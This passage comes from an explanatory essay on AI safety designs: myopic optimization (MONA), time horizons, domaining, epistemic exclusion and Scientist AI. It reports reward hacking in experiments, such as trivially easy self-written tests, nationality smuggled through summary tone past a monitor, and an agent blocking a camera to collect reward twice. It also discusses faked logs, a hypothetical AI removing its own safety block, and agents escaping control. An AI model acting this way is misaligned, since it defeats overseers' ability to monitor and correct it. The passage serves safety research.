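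Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid tests and then for code that passed its own tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and wrote better code. (The researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave training something to improve, and they believe this affected what it learned.)

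In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 fairly favorably, and an English teacher with identical finances much more doubtfully. The monitor caught almost none of this. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

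The third setting was a grid on which a simple agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, so an agent that first obstructed the camera's view could push in both blocks and collect the reward twice. Agents with longer horizons learned this trick, but an agent that optimized one step at a time did not. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

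These results depend on the approval not taking outcomes into account. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by giving it to a copy of the model that was no longer learning and checking the copy's decision. The summarizer soon went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries.

MONA does not prevent a bad act that fits into a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the expected tests and prints the expected answers. The size of a step therefore matters a lot. A chemist can judge one proposed change to a structure, but a step as large as a whole research program can contain a hidden plan. MONA also sacrifices performance wherever the AI sees further than its overseer. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and their approval would hardly have taught AlphaGo to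 play it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, which they think developers can still monitor and patch. Their language-model experiments had only two steps each, so they are good evidence for the mechanism but little evidence of how much performance a real agent would lose.

MONA also conflicts with leaving out human models, because it has an overseer judge every step. Rohin Shah, its senior author, had accepted Garrabrant's point that an AI learns about the people who judge its reasoning.

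### Long-range behavior from short-range training

A system trained one step at a time can still behave in ways that span many steps. A language model learns to predict one fragment of text at a time, yet it writes coherent paragraphs. Working out where the writer is heading helps it predict the next line of a business plan or a chess commentary. Training on prediction can therefore teach a model a good deal about planning without ever rewarding it for a distant result, and a later prompt or more training can put that ability to use. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA only removes an incentive, and that a model might pursue a multi-step reward hack for other reasons, such as a "character" its developers gave it.

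Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that even γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behavior. Their agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more at the current step and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A short-sighted agent should always defect, which averages −1/2 per step, although always cooperating would average 0. Ordinary training with γ = 0 did produce defectors. Adding *population-based training*, in which many agents learn side by side and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth, often led the agents to cooperate, especially in large populations. No agent had to look ahead for this to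 happen, because agents that happened to cooperate scored better and the training program copied them.

The same thing can happen without a population. Again with γ = 0, Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that rarely changes its behavior mostly receives the rewards for cooperating after cooperating (0) or defecting after defecting (−1/2), so it may never learn that defecting gives a higher reward at the current step.

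Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner benefits from its investment. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further.

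Companies apply a similar selection when they release several versions of a product and keep the one with the most returning customers. Even if an AI that designs molecules was trained by scoring each structure separately, the version selected this way could have habits that keep chemists dependent on it.

### Separate instances for separate stages

In his list of principles, Yudkowsky applies myopia to how work is organized. If a job breaks into stages, and it is possible to describe briefly when each is finished, a separate instance of the system does each stage and none considers anything beyond its own result. One instance of the molecule designer might propose structures that fit the binding site, another might discard the toxic ones, and a third might work out how to make the remaining molecules. Yudkowsky adds that whether this approach works depends on the job.

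Planning stages with short horizons can miss slow harms, so Yudkowsky's list includes a separate questioner. It might check whether a plan made with a one-day horizon will have effects over the next year. Yudkowsky would let it look further ahead than the planners because it answers only yes or no, and the answer raises a warning without feeding back into the search for a plan. The system can still predict the distant future to some extent, but it doesn't use those predictions to choose plans.

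Operators could easily undo this separation by answering every warning with a request for another plan, which would make the questioner part of the search. If the questioner misses 5% of harmful plans and every plan is harmful, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To prevent this, operators would have to stop after a warning and find out what was wrong, or at least limit the number of retries.

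Many short-sighted steps can also add up to a long plan, and whoever decides the stages makes that plan. If people decide them, the system can attempt only projects that people know how to plan. If another AI decides them, that AI is a long-horizon planner even if none of its helpers are, much as the modest programs in Carlsmith's imaginary company together plan strategically.

Separating the instances is not enough if developers then score them all on the final result. In the loan variant with the frozen copy, the summarizer and the decision-maker were separate, but the summarizer still learned to exploit the decision-maker once its own reward depended on the decision. A developer who trains the first stage of a drug project on whether the finished drug succeeds would undo the separation by rewarding that stage for its influence on later ones.

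### Whether long-range strategy gives AI an advantage

If long-range strategy is not much use to an AI, developers would give up little by making systems short-sighted. Barak and Edelman argue roughly that it is not much use in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its merits when the work is done, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. Running a company for a decade is a long-term goal. They point out that a dangerous AI with long-term goals would have to beat people assisted by short-term AI, and they doubt that it would have much advantage.

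Barak and Edelman's main reason is that foresight has diminishing returns. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple rules of thumb a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until no forecast beats the long-run average. Barak and Edelman expect business and politics to be similar, because both depend heavily on large numbers of unpredictable people. They support this with Swedish army test scores. Chief executives of large firms had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors.

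They also expect long-range skills to be hard to train. Suppose a reward comes only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. An agent then reaches the reward in about 8% of 50-step attempts, but in only about 1 in 29,000 attempts of 200 steps.

Finally, they doubt that short-term training would produce long-term goals. If GPT-3, an early language model, had aimed to make its whole output predictable, it could have written "blah" over and over, since after ten repetitions another one is almost certain. It didn't, because its training scored one prediction at a time, on text that people had written. They make the same argument about an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future work. Because its training scores each task separately, it would not learn to write a faulty test that lowers its score now but earns easy rewards later. The MONA programming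 experiment has since supported this argument, but it also showed that the result depends on separate scoring. With ordinary training across both steps, the model learned to write tests that made its later work easy.

A commenter under the essay agreed that short, well-defined tasks will suit AI best, and that deliberately focusing on them could significantly postpone serious danger. The commenter gave almost no weight to the Swedish scores, because executives need many kinds of ability and a lot of experience, and companies select them imperfectly. The commenter's main objection concerned how a short-term AI could become a long-term one.

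If an AI writes code for a business, the owners can judge the code by reading it, but this limits the AI to code they can evaluate that way. Running the code and seeing what happens in the first hour usually tells them more. However, training on those results also rewards the AI for faking logs or manipulating user reports. If the owners discover the tampering weeks later and train against it, the AI may learn not to tamper. It may instead learn to avoid only the tampering that someone would eventually discover, in which case the owners have accidentally given it a long-term goal.

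The commenter also imagined a mixture in which 5% of systems are patient, with long-term goals, and 95% have short-term goals. Suppose the short-term systems all tamper whenever they can, and each round of late checks removes 90% of them but none of the patient ones. After two rounds, patient systems make up 84% of those left. A patient system might be no better than a person at long-range planning and still use superhuman short-term skills to avoid detection. So the danger would remain even if Barak and Edelman are right about diminishing returns.

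Another participant replied that companies would take tampering seriously because it would cost them money, just as a dishonest employee does. A third expected companies to settle for whatever made the visible problem go away, since an AI that only looked honest would solve their immediate problem and leave the larger risk to everyone else. The commenter guessed there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

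### How long a task AI can now complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long human experts take. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours, though it may finish them much faster than the expert. The horizon doesn't measure whether the model gives any weight to outcomes five hours away.

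When METR updated its measurements in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, which would make it grow tenfold in a year.

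The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a plausible systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

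Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI will do best where people can check the work. The rest of the data is only a weak test of their claim, because a week of programming is still short-term in their sense, and nobody has measured AI on strategies that unfold over ten years.

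### Restricting long-term planners by law

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen (who also worked on BoMAI), Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that governments should not wait for such measurements. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent that plans for the long term has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not it was trained with reinforcement learning, and they think testing is unlikely to reveal this tendency. They conclude that the law should forbid developers to build such agents above some level of capability, tightly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

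The point about testing is strong because recent models often suspect they are being tested, but it also makes the rule hard to apply. A regulator could ask what horizon a developer used in training, but the prisoner's dilemma experiments show that this number can be misleading, and a model trained only to predict text may still be able to plan. Examining the model's behavior brings back the problem with tests. Controlling computing power avoids both difficulties, but it would affect every large model, including those with short planning horizons, which the rule is supposed to exempt.

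*Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which are much easier to observe than how far ahead an agent plans. An operator can count the actions between human checks and enforce a limit whatever the agent's aims are, although companies want agents that work unattended. Such a limit would still allow a system to carry out a long plan in short runs that are each harmless, leaving notes for the next run.

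## Building an open-ended model of the world

Domaining restricts what a system knows, so the molecule designer would know about enzymes, toxicity and laboratory methods but little else. A system that is short-sighted, or that people check every few minutes, can still know about anything.

A world model is open-ended if nobody has fixed in advance which subjects it may cover. The term "world model" is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to models that predict how an environment changes, to video generators and to learned simulators. The paper adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment, and domaining depends on this.

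### Ruling subjects in

Domaining, as Yudkowsky's list describes it, means that a system should work out only what it needs to know for its task and should ideally think about different subjects separately, so that most of its searches stay within one subject. Yudkowsky thinks many of the threats come from reasoning across subjects. A system working out how to build a tool that moves single molecules should not be thinking about its operators at the same time. It might safely hold some facts about enzymes and a simple model of chemists, but a search that used both could find the structure most likely to impress a chemist.

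Under a companion principle, *whitelisting*, every boundary inside the system should specify what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. If developers forget to allow a subject the task needs, the system does its job badly and somebody notices, but if they forget to forbid a dangerous subject, the system may learn it without anyone noticing.

Whitelisting still requires someone to decide where a subject ends. For example, predicting whether a drug will poison a patient requires some knowledge of biology and of what else patients consume.

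### The fact in the basement

An *epistemic exclusion* is a limit that stops an AI from modeling some part of reality, or allows it only a deliberately crude model. Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* considers how to build an AI that is very good at predicting everything else in the world but does not know, or want to know, what is in one particular basement. The behaviorist genie needs an exclusion for human minds, and an AI that must not think about distant superintelligences needs one for them.

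The contents of the basement affect things outside it. Suppose an AI starts with even odds that the basement holds a freezer, then learns that the house has a high electricity bill, the owner has ordered half a cow, and a phone recording has picked up a low hum. If each clue is four times as likely with a freezer as without one, and the clues are independent, the odds rise to 64 to 1, or about 98%. All three clues would remain even if every document that mentions the basement were deleted.

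Forbidding the conclusion may not work either. An AI trained to predict the electricity bill will do better if it learns that this house uses an extra 40 kilowatt-hours a month, and better still if it learns that the extra use rises in hot weather. According to Arbital, many simple solutions are likely to fail in this way because the AI will build something that serves the same purpose as a model of the basement without technically being one.

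Mathematics has the same problem. Suppose a mathematical AI must never know whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so a rule taught to schoolchildren shows that it is divisible by 9. The AI would have to avoid that rule whenever it saw 333. It would also have to be careful when someone asked it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), because the answer is 333.

Arbital concedes that exclusions can be looser in practice, since nobody needs an AI that predicts everything else perfectly while knowing nothing about the excluded basement. If an exclusion is meant to stop an AI from manipulating its programmers, a vague idea of what programmers are like may be harmless. An exclusion also impairs an AI that designs molecules much less than one meant to predict the whole world.

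A capable AI might also remove the exclusion. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines an AI, slightly smarter than its makers, that notices a strange mental block whenever it tries to think about distant superintelligences. The block looks like a well-meant safety measure, but hostile aliens who had already tampered with the AI would also want it there, so the AI removes the block to check that its apparent makers are real. The post's alternative is to align the AI's own defenses against such manipulation, which its author has "no idea" how to do.

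The story depends on an AI that can inspect and rewrite itself, cares who its makers really are, and has read enough science fiction to have the suspicion. It is therefore a better argument against adding a block to a broadly educated AI than against keeping a narrow one ignorant from the start, because a system with no concept of aliens has no gap to notice.

### Facts that cannot be guessed

Some facts leave no usable traces in the data a narrow system sees. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of vocabulary. However intelligent a system is, it cannot work out English words from mathematics, because nothing in mathematics favors English over Chinese or Klingon. Much of biology and history is also accidental and cannot be worked out from mathematics either.

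Drexler built a plan on this. It assumes that AI can already redesign AI, and it has three steps:

1. An AI writes the smallest possible program that can still learn well. (MDL stands for "minimum description length".) Making the program small removes facts and plans that learning does not require.
2. People teach copies of this nearly empty learner one specialty each, such as aircraft design, and record what they teach. Drexler calls this "knowledge metering".
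3. After a task, people can restore the specialist from a saved copy, so that it does not accumulate what the tasks reveal about the outside world.

People would then combine the specialists into larger systems, with one specialist handling conversation with users. Drexler warns that a system built from safe parts can still be risky. He also admits that the limits of inference are sometimes clear but "may be extraordinarily hard to judge" when the permitted material includes informal knowledge of the world.

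So exclusion should work best where the permitted data are formal and the forbidden facts are historical accidents. An AI could infer very little about who runs the company from atomic coordinates, but it could infer a lot from lab notebooks.

### How much an able agent has to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They did this by showing how to extract the model from the agent's choices.

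Suppose a laboratory robot can run a reaction that works 70% of the time. An experimenter gives it two ways to meet its goal. It can press a blue button and then get at most k successes in its next ten runs, or press a red button and then get more than k. A competent robot presses red when k is 6, since the chance of more than six successes is 65%. It presses blue when k is 7, since the chance of at most seven is 62%. This switch shows that the robot expects about seven successes in ten, even if nobody can find that number inside it.

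The theorem limits how far such an estimate can be from the truth. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain result. Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Then

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent handles goals of up to 101 steps and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, its estimate of the probability of a 50% event is off by at most 0.1. For a 1% event, the limit is about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. The agent may therefore have almost no information about rare events, which in a laboratory could include explosions.

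*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random, agents that see only part of their environment, and agents competent at fewer goals. Acting partly at random therefore doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to act skillfully in an environment without knowing how part of it works. It is less of a problem for domaining, because the model has to cover only the environment in which the agent is competent. An agent that is good at every kind of chemistry experiment must know chemistry, but the theorem does not require it to know anything about elections. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can extract such a model from the choices of a perfectly myopic agent, one that pursues only the immediate result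 of its next action. A system that combines domaining with strict myopia might therefore need to know very little. Both proofs assume a finite world with fixed rules in which every situation can eventually lead back to every other. This last assumption fails when damage is irreversible, as when a laboratory burns down.

### Broad knowledge for a narrow job

By 2019 Drexler was giving more weight to limiting AI by training it for a particular task. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), he accepts that tight limits on knowledge could restrict what a system can do, but argues that a system can be safe without them. His example is machine translation. A perfect translator would need to know about human motives, sports, cultural references and technical subjects, since people write about all of these. But its job is to turn text in one language into text in another, and training for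 that job keeps it focused, even though nobody has formally defined translation.

He also thinks strict compartments would waste useful knowledge. A module that translates chemistry textbooks benefits from what another module learned from mathematics, and one that translates histories of chemistry needs both chemistry and history. He therefore expects the best divisions between subjects to be soft and chosen for efficiency instead of safety.

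In Drexler's larger picture, *comprehensive AI services*, many systems each do a bounded job, and some of them develop new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could. For a drug project, several services might propose molecules while others look for faults, and a single honest critic could expose a bad proposal. Drexler argues that it would be hard for such systems to conspire against their users if they are numerous, differ in their training and information, and don't remember earlier rounds.

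The way people score a service also affects whether it benefits from persuading clients. Suppose a service can recommend plan A, worth 10 if the client follows it, or plan B, worth 8. The client will accept A half the time, but the service can make B sound so attractive that the client accepts it 90% of the time. If the service is scored on results, the expected score is 5 for A and 7.2 for B, so it pushes B. If it is scored on a plan's value given that the client follows it, it recommends A and gains nothing by making either plan sound more attractive. Drexler warns that competition between companies may still favor services that tell clients what they want to hear.

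Translation is a favorable example because the output is short and people can check it against the original. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks resemble it. He also says that the same broad understanding could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation that maximizes profit without constraint. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that many complex tasks do not split into separate services. To write about Drexler's ideas, for example, Ngo had to keep in mind a general impression of all of them, formed through conversations, essays and broad background knowledge.

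Language models have since supported half of Drexler's argument. They have very broad knowledge, and companies use them every day for well-bounded jobs such as translation. But a single general model now does many jobs that Drexler expected specialized systems to do. Often only its instructions keep it to one job, and those are much easier to change than its knowledge.

### A narrow skill that needs broad training

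Domaining assumes that a system can learn its specialty from data about that specialty. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) presents an artificial task in which this assumption fails.

The task uses *parity*, which is whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each example has 64 digits and four switches. Each switch is tied to its own four digits, in positions that the network has to learn. If only one switch is on, the answer is the parity of its four digits. If all four are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 digits tied to the switches.

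To get networks that could do the 16-digit task, Michaud and colleagues trained 40 on that task alone and another 40 on a mixture of it and the four small ones. None of the networks trained on the 16-digit task alone learned it. Of the 40 trained on the mixture, 27 learned it within two billion examples, and most of those needed no more than 200 million.

The small tasks probably help because they supply the parts of the large one. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Once a network has learned the four small parities, it only has to combine four answers. It can compute the small parities in one stage and combine them in the next, and networks with two hidden layers learned faster and more often than networks with one. Of the networks with one hidden layer, 19 in 40 succeeded.

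Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to read a library before learning to drive. The experiment shows that broad training can be necessary, but not how often. The networks also needed only modest breadth, covering the four components of the skill and no unrelated subjects. Similarly, an AI trained from scratch to design molecules might need general chemistry, some physics and perhaps many easy problems about molecules with no practical use, but it would be unlikely to need tax law. If a developer permits only data that look like the final task, the system could fail to learn it. The remedy is to permit data that teach the prerequisites as well, which is difficult when nobody knows what they are, as with the ability to choose a good research question.

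### Cutting a general network down

Developers could instead train a general network and then remove what the task does not need. *Pruning* deletes parts of a network, usually those that matter least to a chosen skill. Michaud and colleagues tried it on small networks that had learned two skills, each built from its own set of simpler skills. They kept the neurons that mattered most to the first skill and deleted as many others as they could. A little more training often restored part of the second skill too, because the two skills shared neurons. How much they shared varied between networks.

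The researchers got better results when, before pruning, they trained the network further on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushed whole neurons toward zero. They could then delete more neurons, and the second skill did not return at any level of pruning.

The results on more realistic tasks concern the network's size more than its narrowness. For recognizing handwritten even digits, the researchers started from a general digit-reader with two layers of 1,200 neurons and required 97% accuracy. Pruning reached that accuracy with smaller networks and fewer examples than training from scratch or *distillation*, in which a small network learns to copy a large one's outputs. Of the three methods, only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

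They also pruned a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to predict Python code. For a given size and amount of new training data, the pruned model did much better than models trained from scratch or by distillation. But after moderate retraining, deleting parts at random worked as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method had not found a "Python" region to keep. The researchers did not test what else the pruned models could still do, and a smaller model that writes good Python might retain much of its other knowledge.

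These results relate to an unsettled question about what makes general models capable. If their generality comes from many separate skills, developers should be able to copy out the ones they want. If it comes from a single general method of thinking, Michaud and colleagues expect equally strong narrow systems to be hard to build.

### Models that people can read

A trained network's world model is hard to inspect, but people can also write one explicitly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI keeps to that specification. If a model of this kind is small, a reader can easily confirm that it leaves something out, for example that no variable represents the basement.

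A small world model makes it easy to check what an AI doesn't know, but that can include things its designers needed to know. Suppose a robot heats flasks. In its model, each heating has a 1% chance of overshooting, and an automatic cutoff then fails 0.1% of the time and causes a fire. The chance of a fire is 1 in 100,000 per heating, or about 1% over 1,000 heatings, and a verifier can prove that figure from the model. But if the real cutoff has worn out and fails 5% of the time, the chance over 1,000 heatings is 39%, even though the proof is still valid for the model.

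Explicit models that leave out society already work where the rules are known or the physics is simple. Chess and Go programs search through positions using the exact rules of the game. ACAS X advises pilots on how to avoid mid-air collisions, and engineers designed it by computing the best advice in a probabilistic model of how aircraft move.

People might also recover an explicit model from an agent that has already learned one. Richens and colleagues tested an algorithm based on their proof and recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the competence their theorem assumes. The errors shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The test used a small artificial world, and recovering a model of a hospital would be much harder, but the method does not require understanding a neural network's internals because it treats the agent as a black box.

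### Specialized systems against general ones

Michaud and colleagues start by observing that the best systems in almost any field are now general ones, and that most "specialized" models are general models with extra training. Earlier work in translation had suggested the same trend. Drexler describes a Google system that handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters than a system for one pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. Larger multilingual systems then improved on them.

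A similar shift happened in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, a version of Gemini, the company's general model, solved five of six. The comparison is imperfect because the problems differed, AI had improved for a year, and Gemini had received extra training in mathematics.

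AlphaFold is the usual example of a specialized model outperforming general ones. Its task has a precise input, a precise output and many known answers, whereas deciding which disease to work on looks more like the tasks on which general models have done better.

### Harm from systems that stay narrow

Domaining does not prevent harms that fall within the permitted subject. An AI that can design molecules without poisoning patients must encode a good deal of information about poisons, which developers would have to deal with separately.

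Christiano and Ngo have disagreed about a slower danger. Christiano argues that trial and error makes AI much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure than at achieving what people want. An AI meant to reduce crime might learn to reduce *reported* crime. Organizations that pursue measurable goals would control more resources, and human reasoning would gradually lose its influence over the future.

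Ngo doubted that narrow systems could do this much damage. An AI would need broad knowledge and long-range planning to hide the true crime rate from surveys, journalists and voters, and it would then pose the familiar problem of a capable agent with bad goals. He also thought the competitive pressure was weaker than Christiano assumed, because the largest technology companies have huge cash reserves and most public institutions are, in his view, nearly impossible to over-optimize. Christiano replied that he had never meant his systems to be narrow or to lack agency. This removes much of the disagreement, but it also makes his scenario a poor guide to what a domained system would do.

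They still disagreed about feedback. Ngo distinguished the quick measurements used to train an AI from the slow ones people use to judge it afterward. A computer can score a molecule in seconds, whereas a clinical trial takes years. An AI trained only on quick measurements has had no practice at gaming the slow ones, so Ngo expected the slow ones to expose most bad behavior. Christiano thought the gap would be smaller, because developers could plausibly collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans and would keep adjusting their training until systems did well on the slow measurements too. Ngo answered that trial and error over years is too slow to shape a system very much. Ngo's argument seems stronger for drugs, where a trial measures something close to what people want, than for a product that companies judge by its sales.

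Ngo accepted that some narrow systems could be dangerous. A single AI might run an electrical grid so essential that one bug would be catastrophic, though he expected ordinary caution to deal with that risk. He worried more about manipulation. Developers can collect a lot of data on how people respond to messages, one person's reaction depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes so slowly that the data stay useful. A system trained to manipulate people would need a good model of them but hardly any other knowledge. Domaining would not impair such a system, so limiting it would require restricting its model of humans.

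## The alternative of removing goals and keeping abilities

An AI with no model of humans would be hard to use for manipulation, but it would also be bad at noticing when another AI manipulates someone. The strongest rival proposal is to keep such knowledge and remove the system's goals instead. On this view, a system can safely understand minds, plans and the whole world if it has no goals about what happens, just as a weather model can predict a hurricane without having any goals. Drexler had already argued that broad knowledge can be safe in a system trained for a bounded job. Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025 and revised in 2026, goes further by removing goals from a system that has no particular job.

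In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, *goal-directedness* is a preference for some outcomes over others, and *intelligence* is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most disasters of that kind. This is the argument from necessary ingredients again, with goals as the ingredient to remove. As a second precaution, Scientist AI has very few affordances, because it can only report probabilities.

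By their strict definition, a program that estimates the probability that a mole is cancerous, and is trained only to make that estimate accurate, has no preference. It would have one if its developers counted errors on cancerous moles twice as heavily as other errors.

### What each version keeps

The table compares the two versions on the four abilities.

| Ability | 2025 proposal | 2026 Predictor |
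|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of itself and its situation | No built-in situational awareness and no memory between questions | No memory between questions, but it must forecast the effects of its own answers |
| Models of other minds | Kept, including models of deceptive agents | Kept |
| Long-horizon planning | Can predict distant effects but has no lasting goals or plans | The same, with any planning done by separate code |
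| Open-ended world model | Kept, with narrow versions as an option | Kept |

The biggest change concerns the AI's knowledge of itself. The 2025 proposal warns that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of a question, so it advises users to leave the AI out of their questions, or to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, much as the counterfactual oracle does. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the system to predict what would happen if people received a particular answer from it. The change is only partial, because in the 2025 design a second copy could already check whether revealing the first copy's answer would do harm.

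Third-person knowledge might be enough for this. The system could predict that sales will fall if "the deployed forecast" is 60% without believing "I am the one forecasting". But unlike Byrnes's self-unaware oracle, the 2026 design does not depend on the system lacking that belief.

The 2025 proposal treats turning Scientist AI into an agent mainly as a danger. But in an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that building an agent from the predictor was the next step after using it as a guardrail. He thought his earlier presentations had overemphasized non-agentic systems.

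Neither version rejects restrictions on ability. The 2025 proposal lists narrow knowledge and short planning horizons among the ways to make agents safer. It also suggests using a general Scientist AI to train narrow ones that know only the relevant fields of science.

### Learning from claims without believing them

A language model learns to continue text as a person would, which may teach it to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. To avoid this, the 2026 design attributes what people write to its source in the training data. The sentence "compound B is safe" in a company brochure becomes "the company's 2025 brochure said that compound B is safe". A claim appears as plain fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement.

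Suppose a compound is equally likely to be safe or toxic. The company's brochure describes it as safe 95% of the time if it is safe and 80% of the time if it is toxic. A system that imitates brochures should give the word "safe" a probability of 87.5%, but a reader who sees that word in the brochure should put the chance that the compound is safe at only 54% (0.475/0.875). If an independent laboratory that is right 90% of the time also calls it safe, the chance rises to 91%.

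The system, called the Predictor, learns to give this second kind of answer. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from combining the evidence with a prior that gives more weight to shorter theories of cause and effect. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for the whole world, so a neural network approximates it, and more computing power should make the approximation more accurate. Each consistent question has one correct probability, so a perfect Predictor could not choose an answer based on the effects that answer would have.

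A second component, the Explainer, generates statements that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. Whenever the data include someone's claim that x, the Explainer has to include "x is true" among its statements. This trains the Predictor to assess facts that are never stated directly in the data.

Bengio and colleagues give requirements for relabeling the data but no finished method. They also assume that the Predictor will learn to treat "x is true" as a question about the world even in subjects where nearly all the data are claims. The assumption is plausible for chemistry, where measurements can expose false claims, but harder to check for questions about people's intentions, which nobody observes directly. They propose testing the assumption by checking whether the Predictor's answers stay consistent when the wording changes.

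### Ignoring the effects of a prediction

*Consequence invariance* means, roughly, that training never favors a predictor because of the effects of its answers. Scoring forecasts after the public has read them, as in the bank-run example, would break this rule. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data collected beforehand. Developers can add later events to the data for a future Predictor, but may not use them to choose between versions of the current one.

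The 2026 paper illustrates the formal definition with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the Predictor forecasts a 60% chance of a rise, the chance becomes 60%, and the same holds for any forecast between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so requiring accuracy would not stop the Predictor from steering the number. To bring it to 10, the Predictor could forecast a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above.

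The starting assumptions are symmetric between up and down, so a consequence-invariant Predictor's forecasts must be too. It must give a rise at 5 the same probability as a fall at −5, and at 0 it must forecast a 50% chance of a rise. The steering Predictor violates this symmetry because it forecasts a 75% chance of a rise at 5 but only a 25% chance of a fall at −5.

This rules out favoring 10 over −10, but a Predictor could still push the number toward 10 from the positive side and toward −10 from the negative side, or toward 0 from both. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not protect against steering toward a target that is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection also depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has, which they have not analyzed.

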